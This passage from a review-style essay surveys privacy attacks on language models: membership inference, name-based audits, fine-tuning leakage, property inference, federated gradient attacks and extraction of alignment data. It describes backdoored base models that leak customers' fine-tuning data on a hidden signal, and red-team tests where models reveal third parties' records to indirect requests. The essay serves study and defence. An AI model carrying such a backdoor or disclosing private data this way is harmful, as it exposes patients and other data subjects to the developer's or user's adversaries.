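The simplest membership inference attack flags any text that the model finds unusually probable. This produces many false alarms, because a good model also assigns high probability to ordinary prose it has never seen. The *likelihood-ratio test* corrects for this with a second model. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, give the ratio as

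Λ(s) = P(s | θ) / P(s | θ_r)

where s is the text, θ is the target model and θ_r is a reference model trained on other data. If both models find a form letter highly probable, the ratio is close to 1 and the attacker learns nothing. If the target gives the newspaper article a probability 1,000 times as high as the reference model does, the target has probably seen it. The attacker flags texts whose ratio exceeds a threshold, which they can set by checking how many ordinary texts it would wrongly flag.

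Several attacks on large models reportedly reached an AUC of about 0.8. AUC is the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen member of the training data a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gets 0.5. But without a list of the training data, these studies treated documents from before the developer stopped collecting text as members and newer ones as non-members. The two groups therefore also differed in date, and an attack can separate them by unfamiliar names and topics, such as an election held after the cutoff, without detecting any memory of individual documents. In controlled tests, where members and non-members came from the same source, the same kinds of attack often barely beat guessing.

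This left open whether the attacks were too weak or the models really gave little away. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, addressed the question with an attack that few adversaries could afford. They trained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on random halves of a pool of web text. For any given text, about half of the reference models had therefore trained on it. The attack measures the target's loss ℓ on the text, which is lower when the model finds the text more probable, and compares it with the losses of both groups:

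Λ = p(ℓ | in) / p(ℓ | out)

Here "in" refers to the reference models that had seen the text and "out" to those that hadn't.

With 128 reference models per attack and a realistic amount of training data for each model's size, the AUC peaked at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and was only 0.553 for the largest model. Repeating data clearly raised the AUC, from 0.620 when a small model went through its data once to 0.744 when it went through half as much data twice. Larger models were also more vulnerable when the amount of data stayed the same.

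An average can hide a few people who are badly exposed, so the attack's most confident answers also matter. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 713 were members, meaning they were in the training data, but half of the whole pool were members too. If only one candidate in 100 were a member and the error rates stayed the same, about 2% of these identifications would be right. Many individual results could also flip if the researchers changed the random order of the training data.

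Hayes and colleagues then tested whether the model would reproduce any of those 713 texts. For the easiest one to extract, an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An attacker can therefore infer that a model trained on a document even when extracting the document is impractical. A model can also reproduce a passage that wasn't in its training data.

These results are good evidence that attackers with fewer resources will also do poorly against similar models, since the researchers had far more than a normal attacker. They are weaker evidence about today's commercial models, which are much larger. *Pretraining Data Exposure in Large Language Models*, a March 2026 survey by Tong, Sun and Nguyen, still lists rare and paraphrased texts among the hardest to detect. Under the survey's definition, a text x counts as seen if some training text x′ matches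 it, so membership can depend on what counts as a match. A rewritten version of the newspaper article might not match the original, but it would expose the man's transplant just as well.

### Asking about a person by name

An audit by name tests for an association between a person h, a property p and a value v (for example, a man, his home and the town of Leeds) rather than looking for a document. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) counts such an association as personal data if it concerns an identifiable person and someone could recover it by reasonably likely means.

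A model may prefer "Leeds" simply because many people live there. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, therefore compare each sentence about the named person with the same sentence about nobody in particular:

association = log P(v | h, p) − log P(v | "this person", p)

They also tested 100 invented names. A model can't have learned anything about people who don't exist, so its answers about them show what it infers from a name alone. Many commercial services don't let outsiders score a sentence of their choice, so for these the researchers had the model complete sentences whose last word they had cut to two letters. They tried several phrasings and checked whether the answers converged.

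Across eight models, confidence was generally much higher for 100 famous people than for invented ones. Confident answers could still be wrong, though. Many models kept answering "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for a phone number.

The researchers then let 303 EU residents test GPT-4o on their own names. Participants chose which properties to check and judged the answers themselves. They rated 45% of the model's top guesses correct, but the rate varied widely.

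| Property | Participants who chose it | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% |
| Eye color | 54 | 72% |
| Town or place of residence | 24 | 29% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% |
| Medical condition | 9 | 0% |

The study's main finding is that GPT-4o got 11 properties right at least 60% of the time. One of the 11 is how many people the participant has killed, which GPT-4o got right for seven out of eight participants, presumably by answering zero.

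Staufer and Morehouse argue that GPT-4o wasn't just guessing the most common answer, because it was also often right about less common traits such as blue eyes. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because blue eyes are common in much of Europe and a European name is a clue. The test may also have helped the model, because its word fragments included the first two letters of the participant's true answer alongside 20 random letter pairs that each contained a vowel. The fragment "bl" could therefore appear only if the true answer began with it. Comparing the results with those for "this person" should cancel some of this help, but perhaps not all.

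Other results also suggest that the model guessed from names. Accuracy was 50% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28% for those who didn't. Accuracy was also slightly lower for people with rare names than for people with common names, even though people with rare names should be easier for a model to tell apart. However, the model was right almost twice as often about facts that participants had seen or posted online as about other facts (61% versus 32%). Part of that gap may exist because the facts people post, such as the languages they speak, are also easy to guess. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully rule out guessing from names.

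For most private individuals, then, the audit is better evidence of what a model can infer from a name than of what it has stored about the person. Exceptions include the prolific writers whom models can recognize from their style. Contact details are usually harder to get. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) found a low success rate for obtaining an email address from a name when the two had rarely appeared together in the training data. When the prompt contained no examples, most of the correct addresses were not recalled verbatim. Many addresses follow a pattern, so a model can sometimes construct one from a person's name and employer.

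### Facts that no document states

Deleting every document that states a fact may leave enough hints for a model to work it out. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on statements about five cities hidden behind codenames. In one statement, "City 50337" was 16,900 km from Sydney. The city was Paris, but no statement named it, and every known city in the data was at least 2,000 km from the hidden one.

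A single distance puts the hidden city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. The distance from a second city gives another circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance normally settles which point is right. After training, the researchers asked the model about the city without including the distance statements in the prompt. It gave the right name 56% of the time on average, while a model that had learned the list of five cities, but not which was which, would be right 20% of the time. An ordinary GPT-3.5 essentially failed when given up to 200 statements in its prompt and no room for step-by-step reasoning. This suggests that the model trained on the statements had located the cities during training and wasn't recalling distances and doing the geometry when asked.

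The model in this experiment had unusually good hints, with about 5,000 statements per city, all in similar form. A pretraining corpus might contain three hints about a man's illness among billions of unrelated pages. Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of the time probably couldn't make the more complex inferences that would matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, so this kind of inference may improve as models grow.

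In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) later repeated the city task on Google's Gemma 3 12B, along with a task in which a model must describe a mathematical function after training only on its inputs and outputs. When they fine-tuned all the layers, the model almost never inferred the hidden city or function. Fine-tuning a single layer worked well for the function they examined and to some extent when the hidden city was Tokyo. In the successful cases, the main effect of fine-tuning was to add one fixed vector to the model's internal state, as steering does.

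Wang and colleagues propose that the vector pushes the model towards a concept it has already learned. A model that has learned a lot about Tokyo only has to learn that the codename refers to the city. If this is right, hints about an obscure person may be much harder to combine, because the model has no existing concept of that person.

Combining hints can also produce false facts. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that the same mechanism leads models to make correct deductions when two concepts are causally related and false ones when they aren't. If several people in the training data live in one village and happen to have epilepsy, a model might conclude that another villager has it too. An outsider asking about that villager couldn't tell whether the answer came from a medical record or a coincidence.

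Removing a fact from a trained model presents a similar difficulty. *Unlearning* methods change the weights so that a model no longer produces particular information. But if the fact that Anna is Ben's mother is removed while the model retains the facts that Anna is Carl's mother and that Carl is Ben's full brother, the removed fact can still be deduced. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested methods on invented families and found that none could prevent even one fact from being deduced this way while keeping the model useful. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, report much better results from a method that also removes selected supporting facts while preserving the model's usefulness. In the family example, protecting Ben's information would require removing a fact about Carl as well.

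### Are the weights personal data?

European regulators disagree about whether a model's weights contain personal data. The Hamburg commissioner's 2024 paper argued that they don't. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, was less categorical that December in Opinion 28/2024. As PPC Land's *Your name tells GPT-4o more about you than you think* (2026) summarizes it, developers can't automatically treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous. People may have rights over the model itself, including erasure, if its weights are personal data. Otherwise, they could still object to what the model writes about them, and a filter on its replies might be enough to address the objection.

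The extraction results are hard to reconcile with a blanket claim that weights hold no records. Nobody could reproduce 70% of a novel from general knowledge of English, and two of the commercial models did so without any attempt to bypass their safeguards. According to Ahmed and colleagues, a German court found in GEMA v. OpenAI that a work memorized in a model's weights can be an infringing copy, as can the text the model outputs. The ruling was under appeal when they wrote in January 2026, and it doesn't decide what counts as personal data. But if weights can contain a copy of a copyrighted work, they can presumably also contain a sentence about a person.

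The Hamburg position fits the evidence better for people who appear in the training data once or twice. Even the strongest membership attacks are poor at detecting single documents, and GPT-4o produced almost no correct details specific to the volunteers. This supports the Board's refusal to give one answer for every model, and suggests that the answer may also differ between people in the same model's training data. For example, a celebrity's date of birth easily passes Staufer's test because anyone can get it by asking the model, but a correct guess that someone called Giulia speaks Italian should not pass, because the model could make it without any data about her.

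The regulators' dispute matters to many people who aren't especially alarmed by what models produce. Participants in Staufer and Morehouse's study considered only 4% of the outputs about them to be privacy violations, but 72% of participants wanted models to erase or correct personal data generated about them. A filter on the name of the man with the transplant could block direct questions, but the article would remain in the weights, and anyone with a copy of an open model could run it without the filter.

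## What fine-tuning exposes

A newspaper article in a pretraining corpus is one page among billions. If a hospital then fine-tunes the model on 10,000 patient messages, each message is a ten-thousandth of the new data, and training often repeats all of it several times. The messages are also full of names, dates and symptoms that the model couldn't have predicted, and training changes a model most where its predictions are worst. At each step, the size of the gradient on the correct next token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. That factor is 0.05 for a word the model gave a 95% probability and 0.999 for a surname it gave 0.1%.

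Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL on news articles and ran a membership attack after each pass through the data. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 54% of the training texts after one pass and 90% after three. Its AUC was 0.895 after the first pass, while Hayes and colleagues, with far more computing power, reached only 0.553 against their largest pretrained model.

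### Comparing the model before and after

The likelihood-ratio test needs a reference model that wasn't trained on the private data. For a fine-tuned model, the attacker can often download a nearly perfect one, the base model the hospital started from. Any difference between the two models comes from the fine-tuning.

Ilić and colleagues' attack looks only at tokens that the fine-tuned model still predicts wrongly. At each of these, it measures how much fine-tuning changed the log-probability of the correct token, then computes

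score = total of the increases / total of the decreases

Suppose a message has four such tokens, with changes of +1.5, +0.9, +0.3 and −0.3. Its score is 2.7 / 0.3 = 9, so the model probably trained on it. A message outside the training set might have changes of +0.4, +0.2, −0.5 and −0.3, for a score of 0.75. The attacker runs each model once per message and trains nothing. Against the small version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the attack caught 66.3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier attack. The attack requires the probabilities of text the attacker supplies, which many commercial services don't provide.

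### Do low-rank adapters prevent this?

Many developers don't retrain all of a model's weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + AB

If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter's rank is 16, A and B together contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W, so an adapter has less room to store individual records. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the same news articles both ways. The table shows the share of training texts that their attack identified.

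| Model | Full, 1% false positives | LoRA, 1% false positives | Full, 0.1% false positives | LoRA, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% | 33.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% | 96.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% | 98.1% | 4.3% |

If one candidate in 100 were a member, an attacker using the stricter threshold on the fully fine-tuned Llama-2 would be right about 91% of the time when they identified someone as a member. With the LoRA version, they would be right about 30% of the time and would miss nearly all members.

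LoRA's protection varies a lot, though. On a different set of news texts, the same attack identified 46.7% of the members of a LoRA-tuned Llama-2's training set at a 1% false-positive rate. In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) reached AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 against Llama-2 adapters, even with training settings chosen to avoid overfitting. They also point out that a published adapter works only with its base model, so its download page usually names the reference model an attacker needs.

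An attacker with similar data can do better still. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) attacked a model fine-tuned with LoRA on a set of chat dialogues. With the base model as the reference, the AUC was 0.51, close to guessing. With a reference fine-tuned in the same way on other dialogues from the set, a stronger attack reached 0.86. A rival clinic might have suitable records for this, but a stranger probably wouldn't.

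LoRA may also be safer partly because it learns less. *JUMP* (2026) tested diffusion language models, which fill in missing tokens instead of generating text from left to right. As the adapters grew, the attack's score rose from 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.94 for full fine-tuning. The larger adapters also did better on unseen text. In *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026), an attack that guesses names masked out of the training data was right 6.6% of the time at rank 4 and 29.9% at rank 32. A hospital that raises the rank to get a better model may lose much of the protection.

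### From membership to a patient's details

*Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,000 plain queries to a fine-tuned Llama-2 produced no exact copies of training answers.

Attackers can have more success if they want one detail about one person. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) took medical and legal questions from Reddit and gave the askers invented names, emails, cities and birth dates, which no model could have learned in pretraining. They then fine-tuned models on the resulting conversations. Their attack searches for plausible answers. For cities and birth dates, it then ranks the best candidates by how much mentioning the target in the prompt raises their probability, much as Staufer and Morehouse did with names.

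For the medical conversations, an attacker who knew only a patient's name and could make 50 guesses got the following results with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5:

| Detail | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| City | 11.1% | 15.7% |
| Date of birth | 0% | 0.2% |

About half of the successes with email addresses were therefore possible without the private data, presumably because many addresses contain the owner's name. An attacker who had the patient's record with the personal details removed did better, finding the city in 22.6% of cases and the date of birth in 2.6%. The attack also worked through the API of a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where fine-tuning raised the success rate for emails from 5.5% to 13.2%. Fifty guesses at an email address is a generous allowance, but a scammer could write to all 50.

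### The make-up of the dataset

A hospital may also want to keep facts about its patients as a group confidential. Suppose 1,950 of the 6,500 conversations in a fine-tuning set come from women. In property inference, the attacker tries to estimate that share,

r = (1/n) × Σ_i P(x_i)

where n is the number of conversations and P(x_i) is 1 if conversation i has the property and 0 otherwise. Here, r is 30%.

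Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, tested this on ChatDoctor, a public set of patients' questions and doctors' answers. They trained some models to predict whole conversations and others to predict only the doctors' answers. They used two attacks:

- **Generation.** The attacker prompts the model to write patients' messages, has another model label each one, and counts. Huang and colleagues used three prompts with 2,000 outputs each.
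- **Word frequency.** The attacker fine-tunes dozens of their own models on similar conversations with known shares of women, and learns how the share affects the words those models use. They then count the same words in the target's output.

The table shows the average error for Llama-3, in percentage points.

| Training and attack | 30% women | 50% women | 70% women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversations, generation | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
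| Whole conversations, word frequency | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Answers only, generation | 23.6 | 5.8 | 14.0 |
| Answers only, word frequency | 8.3 | 7.3 | 10.7 |

Always guessing 50% would give errors of 20, 0 and 20 points when the true proportions are 30%, 50% and 70%. Against models trained only on answers, the generation attack did no better on average than this guess. Patients usually reveal their gender in the question, which these models had not been trained to write, so their output partly reflected the base model. The word-frequency attack was more accurate, but only because the attacker had thousands of similar conversations and knew how the hospital had trained its model. When Huang and colleagues attacked a Llama-1 model without knowing its base model, the error at 30% and 70% rose from about 7 points to 20, the same as always guessing 50%.

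Attacks could estimate the share of patients with a given condition after both kinds of training, probably because doctors mention the condition too. When Llama-3 was trained on whole conversations, the generation attack was off by 0.6 percentage points for mental disorders (true share 5.1%) and 1.8 points for digestive disorders (12.7%). The error was much larger for childbirth, at 4.6 points on a true share of 10.6%. The base model hardly ever wrote about childbirth, perhaps because of safety training, and fine-tuning only partly changed this.

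### The subject of the training data

Someone with the weights of both models can find out what the fine-tuning data was about without asking the model anything relevant. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and calculated the average difference in its hidden states,

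δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

at each of the first five tokens. They then translated δ into the words it was closest to, and also used it to steer the fine-tuned model. One model had trained on risky financial advice. When they asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist while adding a multiple of δ to its hidden states, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

An AI agent based on GPT-5 received these results and had to work out what each of 33 models had trained on. With up to five questions to the models before and after fine-tuning, it identified the general subject or aim in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. The training sets were unusual, including documents about a single false fact and games built around a secret word, so these figures don't show how well the method would work on a hospital's records.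 *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a similar comparison that uses logits instead of hidden states.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by representing baking whatever the text. Removing δ from the hidden states made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, as this explanation implies. Mixing in unrelated web text weakened the trace, even at one web text for every ten fine-tuning documents. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade was no higher than the grade for identifying the general subject. However, the extra text sometimes made the model learn the intended facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no trace, so the risk is greatest for a company whose choice of subject is secret, such as a drug firm working on one disease.

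### When the base model is a trap

None of these attacks requires tampering with the base model. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) shows that someone who tampers with a model's weights before a customer downloads it can later reconstruct individual examples from the customer's fine-tuning data. The altered weights record training examples in a form the attacker can read. Another 2024 paper with the same main title describes poisoned models that make membership inference much more precise.

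*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) shows that the creator of an open model can extract the queries a customer later uses to fine-tune it. Before release, the creator trains the model to repeat its fine-tuning queries when it receives a hidden signal. The creator then sends that signal to the customer's fine-tuned chatbot, which doesn't require access to its weights. Under ideal conditions, this recovered nearly all of the queries perfectly.

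An honest customer can lose the data to a dishonest supplier of the base model, who may be the original developer or someone who uploaded an altered copy. The supplier must be able to access the model after it is fine-tuned. If the developer publishes a checksum, a short code computed from the file, customers can use it to detect an altered copy, but it doesn't protect them against a dishonest developer.

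### Gradients from shared training

Federated training lets several hospitals improve one model without pooling their records. Each hospital computes a gradient or weight update from its own patients' text and sends it to a central server, which combines the updates. But in many models, the embedding layer's gradient is nonzero only in the rows for tokens that appeared in the text, so it reveals which words were used. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 attack that recovered these words and used a language model to arrange them into sentences.

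Newer attacks can recover many texts from one combined gradient. According to *SOMP* (2026), early attacks worked only on short texts or on gradients that combined a few texts, but the later DAGER attack can reconstruct entire batches exactly. *SOMP* proposes a more scalable method that separates the texts without exhaustively checking individual tokens. *TIGER* (2026) reports that older attacks often fail when participants round their gradients or add noise to them, which may have made federated training look safer than it is.

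The server is usually the assumed attacker because it receives every update. It can run these attacks while following the protocol exactly. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* describes attacks by the other participants, who see only combined updates. A hospital in such a scheme may therefore have to trust its partners as well as the organiser.

### Fine-tuning that makes a model indiscreet

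Fine-tuning can also make a model more likely to reveal other people's private information that appears in its context during later use. This changes the model's behaviour but doesn't leak the fine-tuning data.

Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Collapse*, fine-tuned several OpenAI models and Llama-3 on 3,000 invented office tasks. In one version, the assistant looked through emails and files on its own initiative. In the other, it did the tasks equally well but asked before using information from elsewhere. Neither version contained a privacy violation. They then tested the models on PrivacyLens, this time having them choose between acceptable and unacceptable actions. Training on the proactive version lowered accuracy by 70% on average, and by 98% for GPT-4o-mini, while training on the cautious version lowered it by less than 1.5%. These are relative falls, so a 25% fall would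 take a model from 80% accuracy to 60%.

The proactive data was practically a lesson in using whatever information is available, so the results for ordinary datasets are more informative.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic conversations | −24.3% | −20.4% |
| The same, with irrelevant demographic details added | −33.3% | −22.1% |
| Customer support | −17.1% | −18.9% |
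| Code that prints its internal variables for debugging | −20.2% | −18.8% |

Fine-tuning on school maths problems had almost no effect, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the decline. Goel and colleagues suggest that models learn from the harmful datasets to treat any information they can access as free to use. On CIMemories, where models write actual messages, the proactive data lowered scores by only about 15% on average. The falls on PrivacyLens may therefore overstate how much more a fine-tuned assistant would reveal in practice.

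Standard tests did not detect the problem. After training on the empathetic or customer-support data, the models' results on AgentHarm, a safety test, changed by 2% at most, and their scores on a common-sense test stayed level or improved. AgentHarm uses openly malicious tasks, and a model can refuse those but still include a user's diagnosis when asked to write an ordinary email to their landlord.

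Developers can reduce the damage by changing the data. Goel and colleagues scored each empathetic conversation by how far it pushed a model's hidden states away from those linked to protecting privacy. The highest-scoring conversations tended to be long, intimate exchanges in which the assistant echoed the user's feelings. Removing the top-scoring tenth reduced GPT-4o-mini's fall in accuracy from 24.3% to 14.9%. Replacing half of the proactive office data with the cautious version helped less, and accuracy still fell by 65%.

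## What alignment training hides and exposes

Alignment training raises two privacy questions. The first is whether it protects private data that a model holds in its weights, sees in its context or could infer. The second is whether the alignment data itself leaks, which can include people's conversations and their judgements of replies.

### Refusing requests that look harmless

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that resemble harmful examples. A request for bomb-making instructions looks harmful however it's worded, but a request to guess which city a forum comment came from looks like a puzzle. Yan and colleagues point out that requests like the second therefore get past safety filters, and that developers can't remove the underlying reasoning ability without making the model less useful. Whether the guess does harm depends on who wrote the comment and what the person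 asking plans to do, and the prompt usually reveals neither.

Measured refusal rates vary widely, even for the same model. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to name Reddit commenters 1% of the time through the API and 26% through Claude Code. The tests on Llama-2 showed that refusals also offer little protection against someone with white-box access, who can probe the hidden states instead.

A model may also refuse a direct request for a fact and then reveal it when asked indirectly. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, gave 12 open models the invented records of three people and instructed the models never to share one person's data with another. The 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus, a Swiss model, disclosed another person's details in 4% of direct requests, but in 95% of requests where the user supplied a wrong value and asked for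 a correction. The larger Gemma 4 model never disclosed the details in response to either type of request. However, it correctly told users whether another person was born before them in 96% of cases, and a filter that searches for birth dates would miss those answers.

A refusal can also reveal private information. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 32B refused to say whether someone had a mental-health diagnosis for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who didn't. If one person in ten has such a diagnosis, a refusal raises the probability from 10% to 25%. This leak occurs because the model's refusals depend on the diagnosis, so a model that refused the question for everyone would reveal nothing.

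### What alignment leaves in the weights

A model can learn to withhold a passage without forgetting it. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported getting aligned commercial models to emit training text. The Harry Potter extractions by Ahmed and colleagues are a more recent example.

Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, followed memorised text through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method has three stages. Developers fine-tune a model on examples, train a separate reward model to predict which replies people prefer, and then train the first model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The last stage maximises the average of

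r(x, y) − α KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the score for reply y to prompt x, and KL measures how far the model π has drifted from the fine-tuned model π₀. A larger α keeps the two closer together.

Pappu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemini model on synthetic code and found 319 examples that it could reproduce almost exactly. After reinforcement learning on other data, the model still had between 43% and 47% of them memorised. They describe this as a majority, which is a slight overstatement, although some of the other examples may have only just missed their cutoff for a match.

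The fine-tuning data also included invented file paths containing people's names, which the fine-tuned model reproduced in 54.8% of completions. The effect of reinforcement learning depended on α, which sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. The rate was unchanged with the largest α, but fell to 46.8% with a middle value and 12.6% with the smallest. Alignment can therefore erase memorized data as a side effect, but the penalty helps to preserve it. Later training can also increase leakage of secrets in the context, as the tests on OLMo 3 showed.

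### Preference data

Preference data usually consists of a prompt, two replies, and a label showing which one people preferred. In RLHF, only the reward model trains on these pairs. The final model receives a score for each reply it writes, and a single number can contain little information about the text in the pairs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the final model on the pairs themselves, making the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

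Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed a membership attack called PREMIA for this kind of data. It compares the aligned model π with a reference model π₀, usually the version from before preference training:

score = π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x) − π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)

Here y₁ is the preferred reply and y₂ the rejected one. If alignment made the first twice as likely and the second half as likely, the score is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which suggests that the model trained on the pair. DPO training widens the gap between these two ratios, so the attack measures almost exactly what the training changed.

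On pairs of Stack Exchange answers, the attack's AUC was 0.93 against Mistral-7B after DPO and 0.52 after RLHF. The RLHF model also got a better average score from the reward model, so by that measure it was more private without being lower in quality. On film reviews, where people supposedly preferred the more positive text, the AUC was only 0.56 after DPO. Mistral learned to tell preferred from rejected reviews with over 90% accuracy in the first fifth of a pass through the data, so memorising individual pairs would have helped it little.

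The attacker needs the full text of both replies and the model's probabilities for them. An inexact reference model is less of an obstacle, since a smaller model from the same family still gave an AUC of 0.88 against a 7-billion-parameter model. Feng and colleagues attacked only the final models. A reward model trains directly on the pairs, so publishing one may expose data that the chatbot doesn't.

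Pappu and colleagues measured how much text models memorise under each method. They counted an example as memorised only if a control model that had never seen it couldn't produce it. The table includes identity preference optimisation (IPO), a close relative of DPO.

| How the model learned from the data | Whole examples memorised | Invented file paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
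| RLHF, through the reward model | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

The IPO and RLHF results come from different base models, so they aren't cleanly comparable. Models trained with IPO also reproduced hardly any of the file paths, the part of the data that most resembled personal information. There is good evidence that RLHF is more private for whole examples and for membership, but these figures don't show that direct methods readily expose names.

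The last stage of RLHF trains the model on a separate set of prompts. The model had memorised fewer than 0.5% of these prompts, even after 70 passes through them.

### Training on checkable answers

Reasoning models typically learn by writing several solutions to a problem, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the solutions that pass more likely. The model has no fixed reply to copy, so attacks that look for unusually probable text can fail.

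Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, trained the same model on maths problems with ordinary fine-tuning and, separately, with reinforcement learning. After two passes of fine-tuning on worked solutions, an attack based on the probability the model gave those solutions had an AUC of 0.91. After a similar amount of reinforcement learning, the AUC was 0.49, no better than guessing. But reinforcement learning still left a trace in the model's accuracy, which rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on 64 problems from its training and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on 64 others.

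Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, look for this kind of trace by comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning. Their attack combines the change in how often the model solves a problem with the shift in the probabilities of its solutions. AUCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.84, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% the attack identified 7% to 15% of members (problems in the training set). If one candidate in 100 were a member, between 42% and 61% of the problems the attack flagged would be members.

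This is close to a best case for the attacker, who had both sets of weights and some labelled examples from the same source. The attack also depended on the model having room to improve on the problems. On problems it solved every time both before and after training, the AUC was near chance, between 0.49 and 0.55.

An attacker with black-box access can measure how much a model's answers vary. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, found that training on a problem makes a model's solutions to it more alike. They sample many solutions, count the edits needed to turn each into its nearest neighbour, and average the smallest counts, adjusted for length. A low average suggests that the model trained on the problem.

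The mean AUC over eight models was 0.70. On the four models that Zhang and colleagues trained for controlled tests, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.80. For the four public models, the unseen problems came from different collections than the training problems, so the method may partly have detected the type of problem. *LaRA* (2026), which uses hidden states to detect membership, has a similar weakness because its unseen problems come from a 2026 competition.

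An attacker who identifies a maths problem doesn't harm anyone's privacy, but these methods would matter more if a company built its checkable tasks from customers' code or patients' records.

### Matches that exact comparison misses

How much alignment data a model appears to leak also depends on how researchers compare texts. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo 2 13B only the markers that come before a user's message. Developers introduce these markers after pretraining, so the model associates them with its later training data and generates a user's question and an answer to it.

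The researchers first compared 100,000 outputs with the model's fine-tuning examples by edit distance, with a similarity cutoff of 0.9, and found almost no matches. One output, for example, repeated a multiple-choice arithmetic question along with its answer and most of the working, but changed the incorrect answer choices. Its similarity to the original was only 0.70. When they compared embeddings instead, the pair scored 0.99, above their cutoff of 0.95. They estimate that edit distance missed at least nine-tenths of what they could extract.

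Small changes add up over a long passage, so reworded copies that can be identified by comparing embeddings are missed when using edit distance. But a passage can closely match the original in meaning and still get the most private detail wrong, as can text reconstructed from embeddings. A model may also write a common kind of question without having memorised any particular one, which is why Pappu and colleagues used a control model.

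Barbero and colleagues mainly asked whether a competitor could reuse the extracted data. A model fine-tuned on it scored close to one fine-tuned on the original data in most of eight tests, but was clearly worse at following precise instructions. This supports their claim that extraction can steal the data's value for training, but it doesn't mean that ten times as many personal facts leak.

Barbero and colleagues also extracted training questions, some of them word for word, from a model trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. During that training, the probability of some questions rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. Probability-based attacks failed in the experiment by Dai and colleagues, but those attacks scored worked solutions, which the training never used, whereas Barbero and colleagues scored the questions. Zhang and colleagues noticed that models often restate the problem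 at the start of an answer, so rewarding the answer may also teach the model the question's wording.

The extraction method works on open models because their users control the markers around each message. Commercial services normally add these themselves.

### Private data in reasoning traces

Reasoning models write out a trace before they answer, and developers often treat it as a private scratchpad. Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, tested what ends up in the trace. They gave models invented user profiles with 26 details each and asked whether to share a particular detail in a situation such as booking a restaurant. They also told the models to replace private details in the trace with placeholders.

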